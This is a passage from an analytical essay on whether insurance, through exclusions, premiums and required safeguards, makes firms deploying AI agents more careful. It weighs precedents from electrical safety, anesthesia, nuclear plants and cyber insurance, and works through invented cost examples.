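One of the 55 threats is the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that the "rule of two" forbids. No product explicitly covers it, and no exclusion explicitly rules it out. Insurers are excluding AI as a technology, or particular kinds of harm, rather than the permissions that make an agent dangerous.

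CSIS reproduces a bleaker table, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon. It compares 14 categories of AI risk with eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 pairs (80%) as excluded. But a firm doesn't need all of its policies to cover the same loss. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one line, 98 pairs would still count as excluded, even though a firm with all eight policies would have no gap.

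### Do exclusions make firms more careful?

One argument for exclusions is that a firm that has to pay for its agents' uninsured mistakes will try to prevent them. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects firms and insurers to respond to the loss of cover with stronger safety standards. She cites advisers who were already telling companies to keep people in control of high-impact decisions, maintain audit trails and test their models independently. She also notes that insurers' nervousness about cyber risk helped make multi-factor authentication normal.

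The logic is sound. An exclusion replaces insurance that ignores a deployer's precautions with no insurance, and in the invoice example that was enough to make the clerk's check worth paying for again. The evidence is weaker, because advice on social media doesn't show that any company followed it, and Riedenstein wrote before the ISO forms took effect. The cyber precedent also differs from a blanket exclusion, because an insurer that offers cover to firms with a particular safeguard gives them a reason to adopt it, while a blanket exclusion gives them no cover in return.

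CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". In earlier cases, such as workplace injuries and cars, insurers eventually offered cover to firms that met certain conditions. With AI, a growing number of insurers are securing the right to refuse cover at any price. CSIS fears that this will slow useful adoption, because for many businesses an uninsured activity is close to forbidden. It gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which lost their liability insurance in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

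The comparison with tankers seems too strong. Ports turn away ships without the right insurance, but nobody systematically turns away firms whose policies exclude AI. A client may demand proof of general liability insurance, and a policy with CG 40 47 attached can appear to meet that demand. Gallagher warns of this in construction, where many public agencies assume that a standard policy gives broad protection. CSIS concedes that existing policies mostly still cover AI, which is hard to reconcile with calling insurance the leading regulator already. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed AI implementation, but the reason they gave was fear of errors and malfunctions, not a lack of insurance.

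Trout and colleagues call exclusions "perhaps necessary" to correct for risk that insurers never priced, and want regulators to push insurers to end silent cover by a set date. But they object that exclusions leave businesses to fend for themselves. Trout's employer, AIUC, would gain if firms had to buy AI cover separately. A second objection to exclusions doesn't depend on who makes it. An insurer that pays no claims for agent errors learns very little about which agents fail and which precautions work, so it is no better placed to offer cover on sensible terms later.

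### When an exclusion restrains a deployer

The example of the property management firm shows what an exclusion needs to work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm's agent causes one serious injury every ten years at a cost of $800,000, or an average of $80,000 a year. Having an employee review every report the agent closes would cost $40,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of the injuries. That would save an average of $60,000 a year, so the review is clearly worthwhile for society.

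With silent cover and a $10,000 deductible, the review saves the firm only $750 a year, so the firm doesn't hire a reviewer. If its insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion and the firm knows, the review could save it the whole $60,000, which is a good reason to hire one. If the firm doesn't notice the exclusion, it still believes the review is worth $750, and the exclusion doesn't affect its decision until the insurer has refused to pay for an injury.

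This second case may be common. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that most companies don't know they have lost cover. She has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company plans to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. But her claim is plausible, because exclusions arrive in renewal papers, sometimes as a changed definition, and the people who run the agent may never read them.

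The firm must also be able to pay for the loss. If it has only $200,000 to lose, the review saves it only $15,000 a year, so it would rather skip the review and risk the loss. A firm that buys separate AI insurance to cover the excluded losses no longer bears them itself, so any restraint depends on the terms of the new policy.

Even a firm that knows about the exclusion and has the money may respond in a way that supports CSIS. Suppose the agent saves the firm $150,000 a year, while the reviewer and the remaining injuries cost an average of $60,000 a year. The agent is well worth keeping, but an owner who fears the small chance of an $800,000 bill may switch it off anyway. Insurance is meant to remove that fear, and an exclusion restores it for careful and careless firms alike.

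Insurers could avoid this by making exceptions. According to Big "I", Insuraviews expects AI exclusions to split into blanket ones and ones that restore cover for disclosed, auditable AI use. Such an exception could, for instance, cover the repair agent only while a person reviews the reports it closes, which would give the firm a reason to keep the reviewer as well as the agent.

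## The case that insurers will make firms more careful

An exclusion can make a deployer careful, but only by leaving it to pay for its own losses. Some scholars and insurers believe a good policy can pay for the losses and still make the firm more careful than it would be with no insurance. Economists usually expect insurance to make firms less careful, because of moral hazard.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the fullest version of the argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They contend that insurers already do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better than government agencies, which don't lose money when they misjudge a risk. They concede that insurers' interests won't always match society's. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI agents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

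That report has 37 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurer Generali and the broker Aon, but the long list is weaker support than it looks. Four of them work at AIUC, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, and two of the company's founders. AIUC sells certification and insurance, and the report recommends more of both. Four other authors work at QBE, which carries part of the risk on Testudo's AI policies. The report discloses AIUC's interest in a footnote, and also notes that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

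### How paying for failures could lead to fewer of them

Once a customer has paid its premium, every loss the customer avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer could also protect itself by charging careless customers more, but Ben-Shahar and Logue think competition pushes insurers to look for cheap precautions.

An insurer can win a customer by demanding more care. Without the clerk's check, the firm with the invoice agent pays at least $100,000 for insurance and $50,000 in deductibles, a total of at least $150,000 a year. Suppose a rival insurer offers a policy for $60,000 on condition that a clerk checks every invoice. The firm would then pay $60,000 for the policy, $50,000 for the clerk and $25,000 in deductibles, a total of $135,000. It would save at least $15,000 by switching, and the rival, which expects $50,000 in claims, would have $10,000 left for expenses and profit.

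This works only if the clerk actually checks the invoices. In a condensed version of the argument published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers can accept most of an applicant's answers as given, look closely only at customers who make a claim, and refuse to pay those who lied. An insurer could do this with the invoice agent if the firm's records showed who had approved each payment.

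Insurers may also know better than their customers which precautions are worth having. A deployer knows whether it caps its agent's spending, but it probably can't tell how much the cap reduces its losses. If one deployer in a thousand has a serious failure each year, most deployers will never see one, while an insurer with 5,000 customers will see about five a year. Insurers can pass on what they learn. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to landfills to examine how operators dispose of waste and tell them what to change.

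Insurers also have to decide which precautions matter before the courts do. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but nobody yet knows what that means for an agent that issues refunds. An insurer covering the agent can require human approval for refunds above a certain sum, or it can offer a discount for that precaution and let each deployer decide whether to take it. Ben-Shahar and Logue prefer such a menu of prices to a uniform rule, because firms that can take a precaution cheaply will do so and others will pay higher premiums for the extra risk.

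Insurers can also use discounts to reward precautions that mostly help other people. Car insurers have often given 20% discounts for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it protects other owners too. Trout and colleagues see a parallel in agent firewalls, which would stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies. No single deployer gains enough from a firewall to pay what it is worth to all of them, but an insurer that covers many of them might.

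All of this depends on firms needing insurance. In *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, Logue (2015) notes that most people can't get a mortgage without home insurance or legally drive without car insurance, and that many professionals can't work without liability cover. In the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who have all worked for AIUC, argue that AI vendors similarly need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and so must adopt whatever safeguards the insurer requires. Their example is insurance that smaller vendors bought to match Microsoft's promise to protect its customers from copyright claims, but such claims have little to do with agents acting alone.

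For now this is the weakest part of the case. Clients commonly ask for proof of general liability insurance, but there is little sign that they ask for AI cover, so a deployer that doesn't want to pay a clerk can buy from a laxer insurer or go without.

The effect can be much stronger when firms have no such choice, as with workers' compensation, the US insurance for injuries on the job. States generally require employers to buy it, and it pays injured workers whether or not the employer was careless. Insurers also adjust each employer's premium to its own claims record, a practice known as experience rating. According to the Cato Institute article, there is direct evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. A small firm has so few injuries that its record is a poor measure of how careful it is, and the same would be true of a small deployer with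 one or two agents.

### Electrical fires and Underwriters Laboratories

Trout and colleagues rely on several precedents from other industries. The closest to AIUC's own business is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers facing a new fire hazard founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment and certify what passed. Insurers came to treat the UL mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and shops and wholesale buyers began to look for it. Electrical codes, drafted by another body that insurers had set up, later required certified products for some uses.

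The report's main figures are about a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard for it in late 1996, and the US electrical code required it in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly a quarter, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

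It is hard to credit insurers with much of that fall. The figures start a century after insurers founded UL, which they no longer fund, and the device spread through a code that governments enforce. Comparing two yearly totals also doesn't separate the device's effect from the effects of newer wiring and safer appliances. Insurers can claim to have created an institution that outlasted their support, but Trout and colleagues give no fire figures for the decades when insurers funded it.

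### Anesthesia and the Closed Claims Project

The evidence from anesthesia is better because insurers tied premiums to particular precautions. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) set up the Closed Claims Project. It collects confidential files on settled claims so that doctors can study what went wrong and write better rules.

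Trout and colleagues report that anesthesiologists who adopted the resulting practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths from anesthesia fell from roughly one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 two decades later. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

Some insurers have set terms much like those that Trout and colleagues want for agents. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), an Alabama insurer introduced a 20% credit in July 1990 for anesthesiologists who agreed to monitor patients' blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide and to document the monitoring. A California insurer said in APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* that it was writing the American Society of Anesthesiologists' monitoring standards into its policies.

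But the discounts seem to have come too late to explain most of the improvement. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reported that insurers cut premiums after noticing that they were paying out less on anesthesia claims. In Colorado, an insurer issued voluntary safety guidelines without offering a discount, and claims fell there too. The insurer credited its guidelines, and if it was right, its advice did more to reduce claims than its pricing did.

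High premiums may have done more than discounts to make anesthesia safer. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* says that the cost of malpractice insurance prompted Harvard's hospitals to discuss monitoring guidelines in 1983. It also mentions better monitoring devices and a 1982 television documentary about deaths under anesthesia. In *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, Pierce, then APSF's president, gave the new standards and devices much of the credit for the decline in premiums, but he also listed better training and more capable doctors and said that the precise reasons might never be known.

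Even the monitors' effect on deaths is uncertain. A review of randomized trials, cited in *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, found that blood-oxygen monitors cut episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Deaths are so rare that the trials were too small to detect such an effect.

The tenfold figure is also uncertain. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* puts the US death rate at 1 in 1,000 in 1940 and about 1 in 15,000 recently. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* finds that most recent studies show a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s. Researchers count these deaths in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the rate was 1 in 1,000 in 1940 and 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s, it had already fallen tenfold before the Closed Claims Project began. Insurers probably helped continue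 a trend that doctors had started.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, other operators realized how much uninsured damage an accident could do to their own plants. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training, sends experts from one plant to inspect another, and shares incident reports. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, reinforced these efforts by giving safer plants discounts. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' findings.

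Trout and colleagues write that serious incidents then declined sharply. They also say that insurers had judged the risk well from the start. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. If so, insurers can price a new technology with very little claims history, provided they can send engineers to inspect it. Trout and colleagues cite Trout's own earlier article for this.

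The discounts were one of several pressures on operators. Federal regulators tightened their rules after the accident, and every operator knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry. Trout and colleagues give no figures for how much incidents fell, and because such events are so rare, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurance.

### Do agents meet the same conditions?

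In each of these cases, insurers or their customers had time to learn, shared what they learned, and knew who would pay for an accident. Insurance for AI agents differs on all of these points.

| | Electrical equipment | Anesthesia | Nuclear plants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Very slow | Months |
| Shared knowledge | Joint laboratory | Pooled claims files | Pooled incident reports | Little so far |
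| Who paid for accidents | Property insurers, whoever was at fault | Doctors' liability insurers | Operators and their mutual, for damage to plants | Often unclear |
| Competition between insurers | Many insurers, one laboratory | Many insurers, one profession's standards | One mutual | Several sellers with different terms |

The most serious difference is the pace of change. A certified lamp stays the same after it leaves the laboratory, but an agent can change overnight when its developer updates the model. The sparking detector took about three years to get from a UL standard to the electrical code. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents would be able to complete tasks about 500 times as long after three years.

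They estimate that one cycle of building a product, using it and learning from it takes about eight months for agents, ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants, so they think insurers could improve agents much faster than cars or nuclear plants. Standards can change quickly too. AIUC revises AIUC-1 and retests certified agents every quarter, while the general AI management standard ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years. But the long delay before claims affect prices could cancel much of the advantage of this speed.

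The lack of shared data would be easier to fix. US law already allows insurers to pool claims data. Trout and colleagues blame competition for insurers' reluctance to do so, because in a new line of business an insurer profits from knowing what its rivals don't. Cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have less reason to hoard data about agents, since it goes out of date within months. But that also makes the data less valuable to share.

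An insurer's incentive to prevent mistakes also depends on whose losses it covers. The insurers that founded UL covered buildings, so they lost money in a fire even if nobody was legally to blame. The same is true of an agent insurer only if it covers the deployer's own losses, as Cowbell plans to. Under a liability policy like Armilla's, the insurer pays for a mistake only when someone can hold its customer liable.

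Of the three precedents, anesthesia is probably the most useful to agent insurers, because its success didn't depend on having a single insurer or a handful of nearly identical customers. It did depend on a profession willing to study its own mistakes and agree on rules, but the companies that deploy agents have no such profession in common.

### What the argument predicts

Trout (2025) is more cautious in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' demands on firms more than make up for moral hazard. He sees much less room for insurers to reduce harm from product accidents and small risks, because firms already fear losing customers. Insurers could do the most about catastrophes, where that fear is a poor guide to how careful firms should be. But he thinks insurers are unlikely to achieve this among the leading AI developers unless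 governments require those developers to buy carefully designed insurance.

By this reasoning, insurers should matter least for everyday mistakes like the one Air Canada's chatbot made, which the airline moved to fix after one complaint. Yet today's AI policies are best suited to cover losses of that kind. Insurers should matter more when an agent sends money to the wrong accounts without anyone noticing, or when it could cause a single loss larger than its deployer can pay.

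If Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument holds for agents, insurers should quote a deployer a clearly lower price when a person approves the agent's payments, perhaps lower by the 15% to 25% that anesthesiologists saved. As insurers learn which permissions lead to claims, their requirements should become more alike, and large customers should start to ask for AI cover in their contracts. Above all, insured firms should have fewer losses per thousand tasks their agents perform.

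That last prediction is about how safe each task is, not how many tasks agents do. Trout and colleagues praise car insurers for helping to cut deaths per mile during a century in which people drove far more miles, and they want insurance to speed up the use of agents. A deployer could meet every condition in its policy and still give agents more of its work each year. On this view, insurance would restrain the riskiest kinds of autonomy and make firms more comfortable with the rest.

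The argument would be weaker if premiums kept following revenue rather than agents' permissions, if insurers dropped their requirements to win customers, or if certified agents failed as often as similar uncertified agents. A lower loss rate among insured firms wouldn't by itself show that insurance makes firms more careful, since careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance or get a good price. A better test would compare the same firms before and after they bought a policy. If they then gave their agents wider permissions and had more losses per task, insurance would be making them less careful.

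## The case that insurance leaves risk unchanged or adds to it

Insured firms may be no safer than uninsured ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that AI insurers will base premiums on crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Those measures may keep an insurer solvent, but a firm has little reason to spend more on safety if doing so doesn't lower its premium.

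Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Kenneth Abraham, another legal scholar, had already questioned this use of insurance. They called the claim that insurance can reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard, the "regulation thesis." Trout cites their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* for cases in which insurers failed to curb moral hazard, underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. According to Trout, skeptics see insurers' safety efforts as only a superficial fix for a problem that insurance created.

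### What it takes to undo moral hazard

Suppose a firm's coding agent can change the firm's live customer database. If the agent can make changes without approval, there is a 4% chance each year that it wipes the database, which would cost the firm $1 million. Having a person approve each change reduces the chance to 1% but costs $20,000 a year in staff time. An uninsured firm would require approval, because it reduces expected losses by $30,000 a year, more than the staff time costs.

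Now suppose an insurer covers the whole loss and never asks how the firm runs its agent. Approval then saves the firm nothing, so the firm drops it and the risk rises to 4%.

A deductible restores only a little of the firm's incentive. With a $100,000 deductible, approval saves the firm only $3,000 a year. For approval to be worth its cost, the deductible would have to be about $667,000, which would leave the firm paying two-thirds of the loss it wanted to insure.

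With monitoring, the insurer can charge less for an agent that needs approval. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the premium could be $10,000, compared with $40,000 for an agent that works without approval. Approval and the cheaper policy would together cost the firm $30,000, saving it $10,000. But the insurer has to check that someone does approve the changes, for instance by reading the agent's logs. If that costs more than $10,000 a year, the firm is better off paying the higher premium and letting the agent work alone.

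Even perfect monitoring only brings this firm back to the 1% risk it had without insurance. To reduce risk below that level, insurance has to correct something that makes the firm careless. Trout lists several possible causes, including overconfidence, pressure from competitors, and having too little money to pay for the harm. He also notes that moral hazard depends mainly on how much a policy will pay. A policy with a $25,000 sublimit for AI gives a large firm little protection, so it probably won't make the firm careless.

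### What cyber insurance was supposed to do

Much of the skeptics' evidence comes from cyber insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to help that market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a regulation could take far longer to pass. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the market grew but insurers never found a set of best practices and spread them through discounts.

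Cyber insurers had little data to start with. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring firms to disclose thefts of personal data, and early cyber policies mostly covered such thefts because insurers had at least some figures on them. Firms generally didn't have to report other attacks, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022. The data insurers did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

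Agents' mistakes can be just as hard for outsiders to see. Schwarcz and Wolff give the examples of agents placing unwanted orders or transferring funds incorrectly, errors that a firm can often keep to itself.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that AI systems are much cheaper to stress-test than nuclear reactors. Insurers also already know what some consequences cost, such as a copyright lawsuit. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't price agents at all, but it is less convincing on whether they can reward precautions. A test can show how an agent behaves, but not whether staff will still be checking its work six months later.

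Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to handle some AI risks reasonably well, such as those from self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may be common enough to model. Agents that do office work are harder for insurers to handle because their tasks vary so much and their failures are less visible.

### Questionnaires, controls and competition

Cyber insurers have mostly judged applicants by long questionnaires. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts that lack it. Even Trout and colleagues agree that policyholders often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. A questionnaire about agents would have the same problem. A firm could say that a person approves every payment even if that person approves hundreds an hour without reading them.

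Even accurate answers are of limited use if insurers don't know which precautions work. Cyber insurers commonly require firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers often lack good evidence about which of these measures are most effective.

The available data can be misleading. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls for their AI systems. That figure alone doesn't show whether access controls prevent breaches, because companies without a breach may have lacked them just as often. To find out, an insurer needs to know what precautions all its customers take, including those that never make a claim.

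There is some evidence that insurers have improved security anyway. Trout points out that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication, and continuously scan their customers' systems. CSIS goes further, writing that underwriters' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice for years. Yet the same paper says the market matured without the means to verify what customers were doing. Both could be true, since insurers can get thousands of firms to adopt the same checklist without finding out how well each firm follows it.

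Competition makes it harder for insurers to keep checking customers carefully. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and insurers that refuse may lose business. Trout and colleagues say underwriters lose influence over their customers in a "soft market", when insurers compete hard on price and terms. They think firm minimum standards could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier.

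The invoice agent example shows how this could happen. In the optimistic version, an insurer won the firm's business with a $60,000 policy that required a clerk to check every invoice, and the firm paid $135,000 a year in total. Suppose another insurer underestimates the risk and charges $60,000 without requiring a clerk. The firm would pay $110,000 a year, $60,000 for the policy and $50,000 in deductibles, so it would switch and stop checking invoices. The new insurer's claims would average $100,000 a year, and it would eventually have to raise its price, but it might take years to find out that the price was too low.

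An insurer that knows how to make its customers safer may also gain less from doing so than one might expect. In the pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose, profit is a fixed share of the premium. If that share is 10%, an expected loss of $90,000 leads to a premium of $100,000 and a profit of $10,000. If the expected loss is halved, the premium falls to $50,000 and the profit to $5,000. The insurer keeps the savings from any losses it prevents before the policy runs out, but at renewal it may have to pass them on to its customer through a lower premium.

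*The Dark Side of Insurance* applies this reasoning to the whole industry, arguing that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in risk continuing to exist. They do have that interest, but one insurer can't keep risk high by itself, and if it tries, it may lose customers to a rival that offers safer firms a lower price. The argument better explains why insurers spend too little on safety research that would benefit the whole industry.

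### Lawyers who keep the findings private

Insurers should learn the most right after a loss, when investigators work out what went wrong. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about what happens after a cyberattack. The victim's lawyers often hire the investigators, which under US law can keep the findings from anyone who later sues.

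To protect that secrecy, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend better defences to the client and, increasingly, not to write a final report at all. One investigator said you never comment in writing on a client's security, even if its password was "passw0rd".

Insurers almost never received written findings and mostly got phone calls instead. One broker described lawyers who showed slides but wouldn't let insurers take screenshots. An underwriter whose company had lost heavily on ransomware in 2020 said that its new approach to pricing came "from my understanding and not from real data".

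Insurers had a reason to put up with this. They also pay when a customer loses a lawsuit, so a report showing the customer was careless could cost them money. Some interviewees thought insurers were also afraid of losing business if they asked for more. One insurer said most insurers wouldn't know how to read a forensic report anyway.

The same conflict could arise with agents. Suppose an agent sends clients' money to the wrong accounts because an employee had switched off the approval step. A written report would help the deployer fix the problem and the insurer price it, but it would also help the clients prove negligence. If the agent loses the deployer's own money, the deployer may face no lawsuit and have less reason for secrecy. So insurers may learn more from policies that cover a customer's own losses than from policies that cover only liability, though customers may still hide facts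 that could lead to a denied claim.

Trout accepts this criticism and says the only real remedy is for governments to require more disclosure and clarify liability. But by the time of the interviews, around the start of 2022, one insurer had already refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and another had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over such reports. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurers encourage or require structured reports before they settle major claims.

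### Do insured firms have smaller losses?

One way to test whether some insurers are better at this than others is to compare their loss ratios, the share of premiums each pays out in claims. According to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, the ratios of the country's ten largest sellers of stand-alone cyber insurance ranged from 20.1% to 112.8% in 2022.

The insurer with the lowest ratio may have made its customers safer, but it may also have picked safer customers, charged more for the same risk, or been lucky. Luck matters in such a young market. For 2020, BaFin reported ratios from 0% to around 275% and concluded that insurers' claims experience was not yet stable. The kind of customer also matters, as the ratio that year was 53.0% for large companies and 42.1% for all customers.

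Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It reports that the losses of German companies with cyber insurance rose by around 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. Allianz attributes the smaller increase to customers' greater awareness of risk, the security measures insurers require, and the help insurers provide. However, Allianz sells cyber insurance, and it cites only "insurance industry figures" without explaining how they were calculated.

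The gap may instead arise because safer firms are more likely to be insured. If careful firms are more likely to buy insurance, that would explain why insured firms' losses are lower, but not why those losses grow more slowly. Selection could also explain the slower growth if insurers became choosier over the four years.

Suppose an insurer starts with five careful customers, each with expected losses of €10,000 a year, and five careless ones, each with expected losses of €30,000, for a total of €200,000. Over four years, attacks get worse and every firm's expected losses rise by 250%, to €35,000 for a careful firm and €105,000 for a careless one. If the insurer meanwhile replaces its careless customers with careful ones, its customers' expected losses total €350,000, an increase of only 75%. That is close to Allianz's figure, even though no firm has become safer.

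When insurers require a safeguard such as multi-factor authentication, they probably turn some firms away and lead others to adopt it. The German numbers don't show how many firms are in each group.

Insured and uninsured firms differ in other ways. ZEW Mannheim's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* describes a survey of around 1,200 German companies in spring 2025. About 58% of chemical and pharmaceutical companies had cyber insurance, compared with about a quarter of media service providers, according to heise's *Protection against attacks*. The researchers suggested that chemical and pharmaceutical companies have a particular need for security, which would give them reason to invest in it with or without an insurer.

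Some of the improvement may not depend on insurance. Lagonsin (2026), in *German SMEs face lower cyber losses, but risks stay high*, reports on a survey by the insurer HDI of about 1,100 self-employed people and people at small and medium-sized businesses. The average loss from a successful cyberattack had fallen sharply, to about €25,000. If businesses in general are getting better at limiting the damage, insurers aren't responsible for all of their customers' improvement.

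The two German growth rates may not measure the same thing. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach, so if the 70% figure includes only what insurers paid, it leaves out most of the losses.

Selection, luck and differences in measurement could together account for the spread in loss ratios and the gap in growth rates. Neither figure is therefore good evidence that insurance makes firms safer, though both are consistent with that. The skeptics' view is also unproven, because Schwarcz and Wolff rely on history and interviews rather than a comparison of similar firms with and without insurance.

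### Safer tasks, but more of them

Insurance could also increase the total risk from agents while making each task safer. An insured agent is easier for a vendor to sell and for a cautious manager to approve. When ElevenLabs announced its policy, it said its voice agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". It added that certification and insurance give companies the confidence to use agents in "mission-critical workflows".

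The reassuring comparison with an employee leaves out how easily a company can expand an agent's work. To have people answer ten times as many calls, a company has to hire and train more of them, while with an agent it may mostly have to pay for more computing. Trout and colleagues also point out that employees' minds aren't all updated at the same time, as copies of an agent can be.

Supporters of insurance welcome this faster adoption, and AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output over a decade depends on insurers' contribution. Trout and colleagues explain that AIUC got this number by changing one input in an International Monetary Fund estimate of AI's effect on growth, so it is very rough.

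Total harm can rise while the technology gets safer, as AIUC's own data show. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents involving advanced AI systems grew by about 100% a year, while its index of the systems' use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. Insurance is very unlikely to have caused this growth, because so few firms had AI policies, but it could add to growth of this kind.

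The invoice agent could follow the same pattern. Suppose the clerk's check halves the agent's error rate, and the insured firm then feels safe enough to give it 300,000 invoices a year instead of 100,000. The agent would average 7.5 errors a year instead of five, and their yearly cost would rise from $150,000 to $225,000.

Giving the agent the 200,000 extra invoices reduces losses if people would have made more than five errors on them. But it becomes a problem when the firm doesn't pay for the extra risk it takes.

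Trout replies that even if insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, their premiums will rise with how much a firm does, and higher premiums will discourage excessive activity. This is plausible for the companies that develop advanced AI, his main subject, because their revenue tends to grow as people use their models more.

The price of insurance restrains deployers less, because a premium based on revenue doesn't rise when a deployer, such as a manufacturer, lets an agent handle more of its invoices. The manufacturer pays for the extra checks and deductibles, but the insurer bears the rest of the extra losses. The manufacturer will therefore give the agent some invoices that it would have left to its staff if it had to pay the whole cost itself.

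### When no one is liable

Liability insurance can put a price only on harm that the insured company would have to pay for. Weil and Arnold write that a company might escape liability because of gaps in existing law, new legal protections for AI companies, federal laws that override state ones, or lack of enforcement. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which Riedenstein explains was meant to give people harmed by AI systems the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

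Contracts can remove liability too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that developers sell software "as-is" and disclaim all liability in terms that customers have to accept. US courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but disclaimers for software still stand. According to CSIS, caps on vendors' liability shift the remaining risk to deployers, and from deployers to consumers.

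Suppose a flaw in a vendor's agent costs each of 200 deployers $5,000 a year, or $1 million in total, and the vendor could fix it for $100,000. If the vendor has disclaimed liability, its own premium won't reflect any of that $1 million. The deployers' premiums might, but the deployers can't fix the agent. An insurer that pays a deployer's claim can usually take over the deployer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but here the deployer has signed that right away.

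A vendor's disclaimer may not matter so much for autonomy, though, because it leaves the loss with the deployer, which decides what the agent may do and can narrow its permissions or have someone check its work. The disclaimer mainly reduces the vendor's incentive to build a safer agent. The deployer loses its own incentive to be careful when it can pass the loss on to customers, or when customers don't think the loss is worth suing over, since few people would spend months pursuing C$650, as Moffatt did.

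When it is unclear whether a court would hold a deployer liable, an insurer may save more money by hiring good lawyers than by making the agent safer. Trout therefore wants governments to assign liability clearly, and for certain catastrophes he favours making AI developers pay whether or not they were negligent. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that more liability would mostly bring more lawyers and symbolic safeguards. They prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

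Their example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which Trout also welcomes. But the law applies to large AI developers, so an insurer won't learn much from it about how often a retailer's agent pays refunds it should have referred to a manager.

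## Can insurers tell careful deployments from careless ones?

The firm whose coding agent can change its live database would pay $10,000 a year for insurance if a person approves each change, and $40,000 if nobody does. Those prices assume the insurer knows which kind of firm it is insuring. Suppose half its customers are of each kind and it can't tell them apart. It has to charge them all the average, $25,000. A careful firm might pay $15,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, but not $25,000, so it goes without insurance. The careless firms stay because the policy costs less than their expected losses. Once only they are left, the insurer has to charge $40,000.

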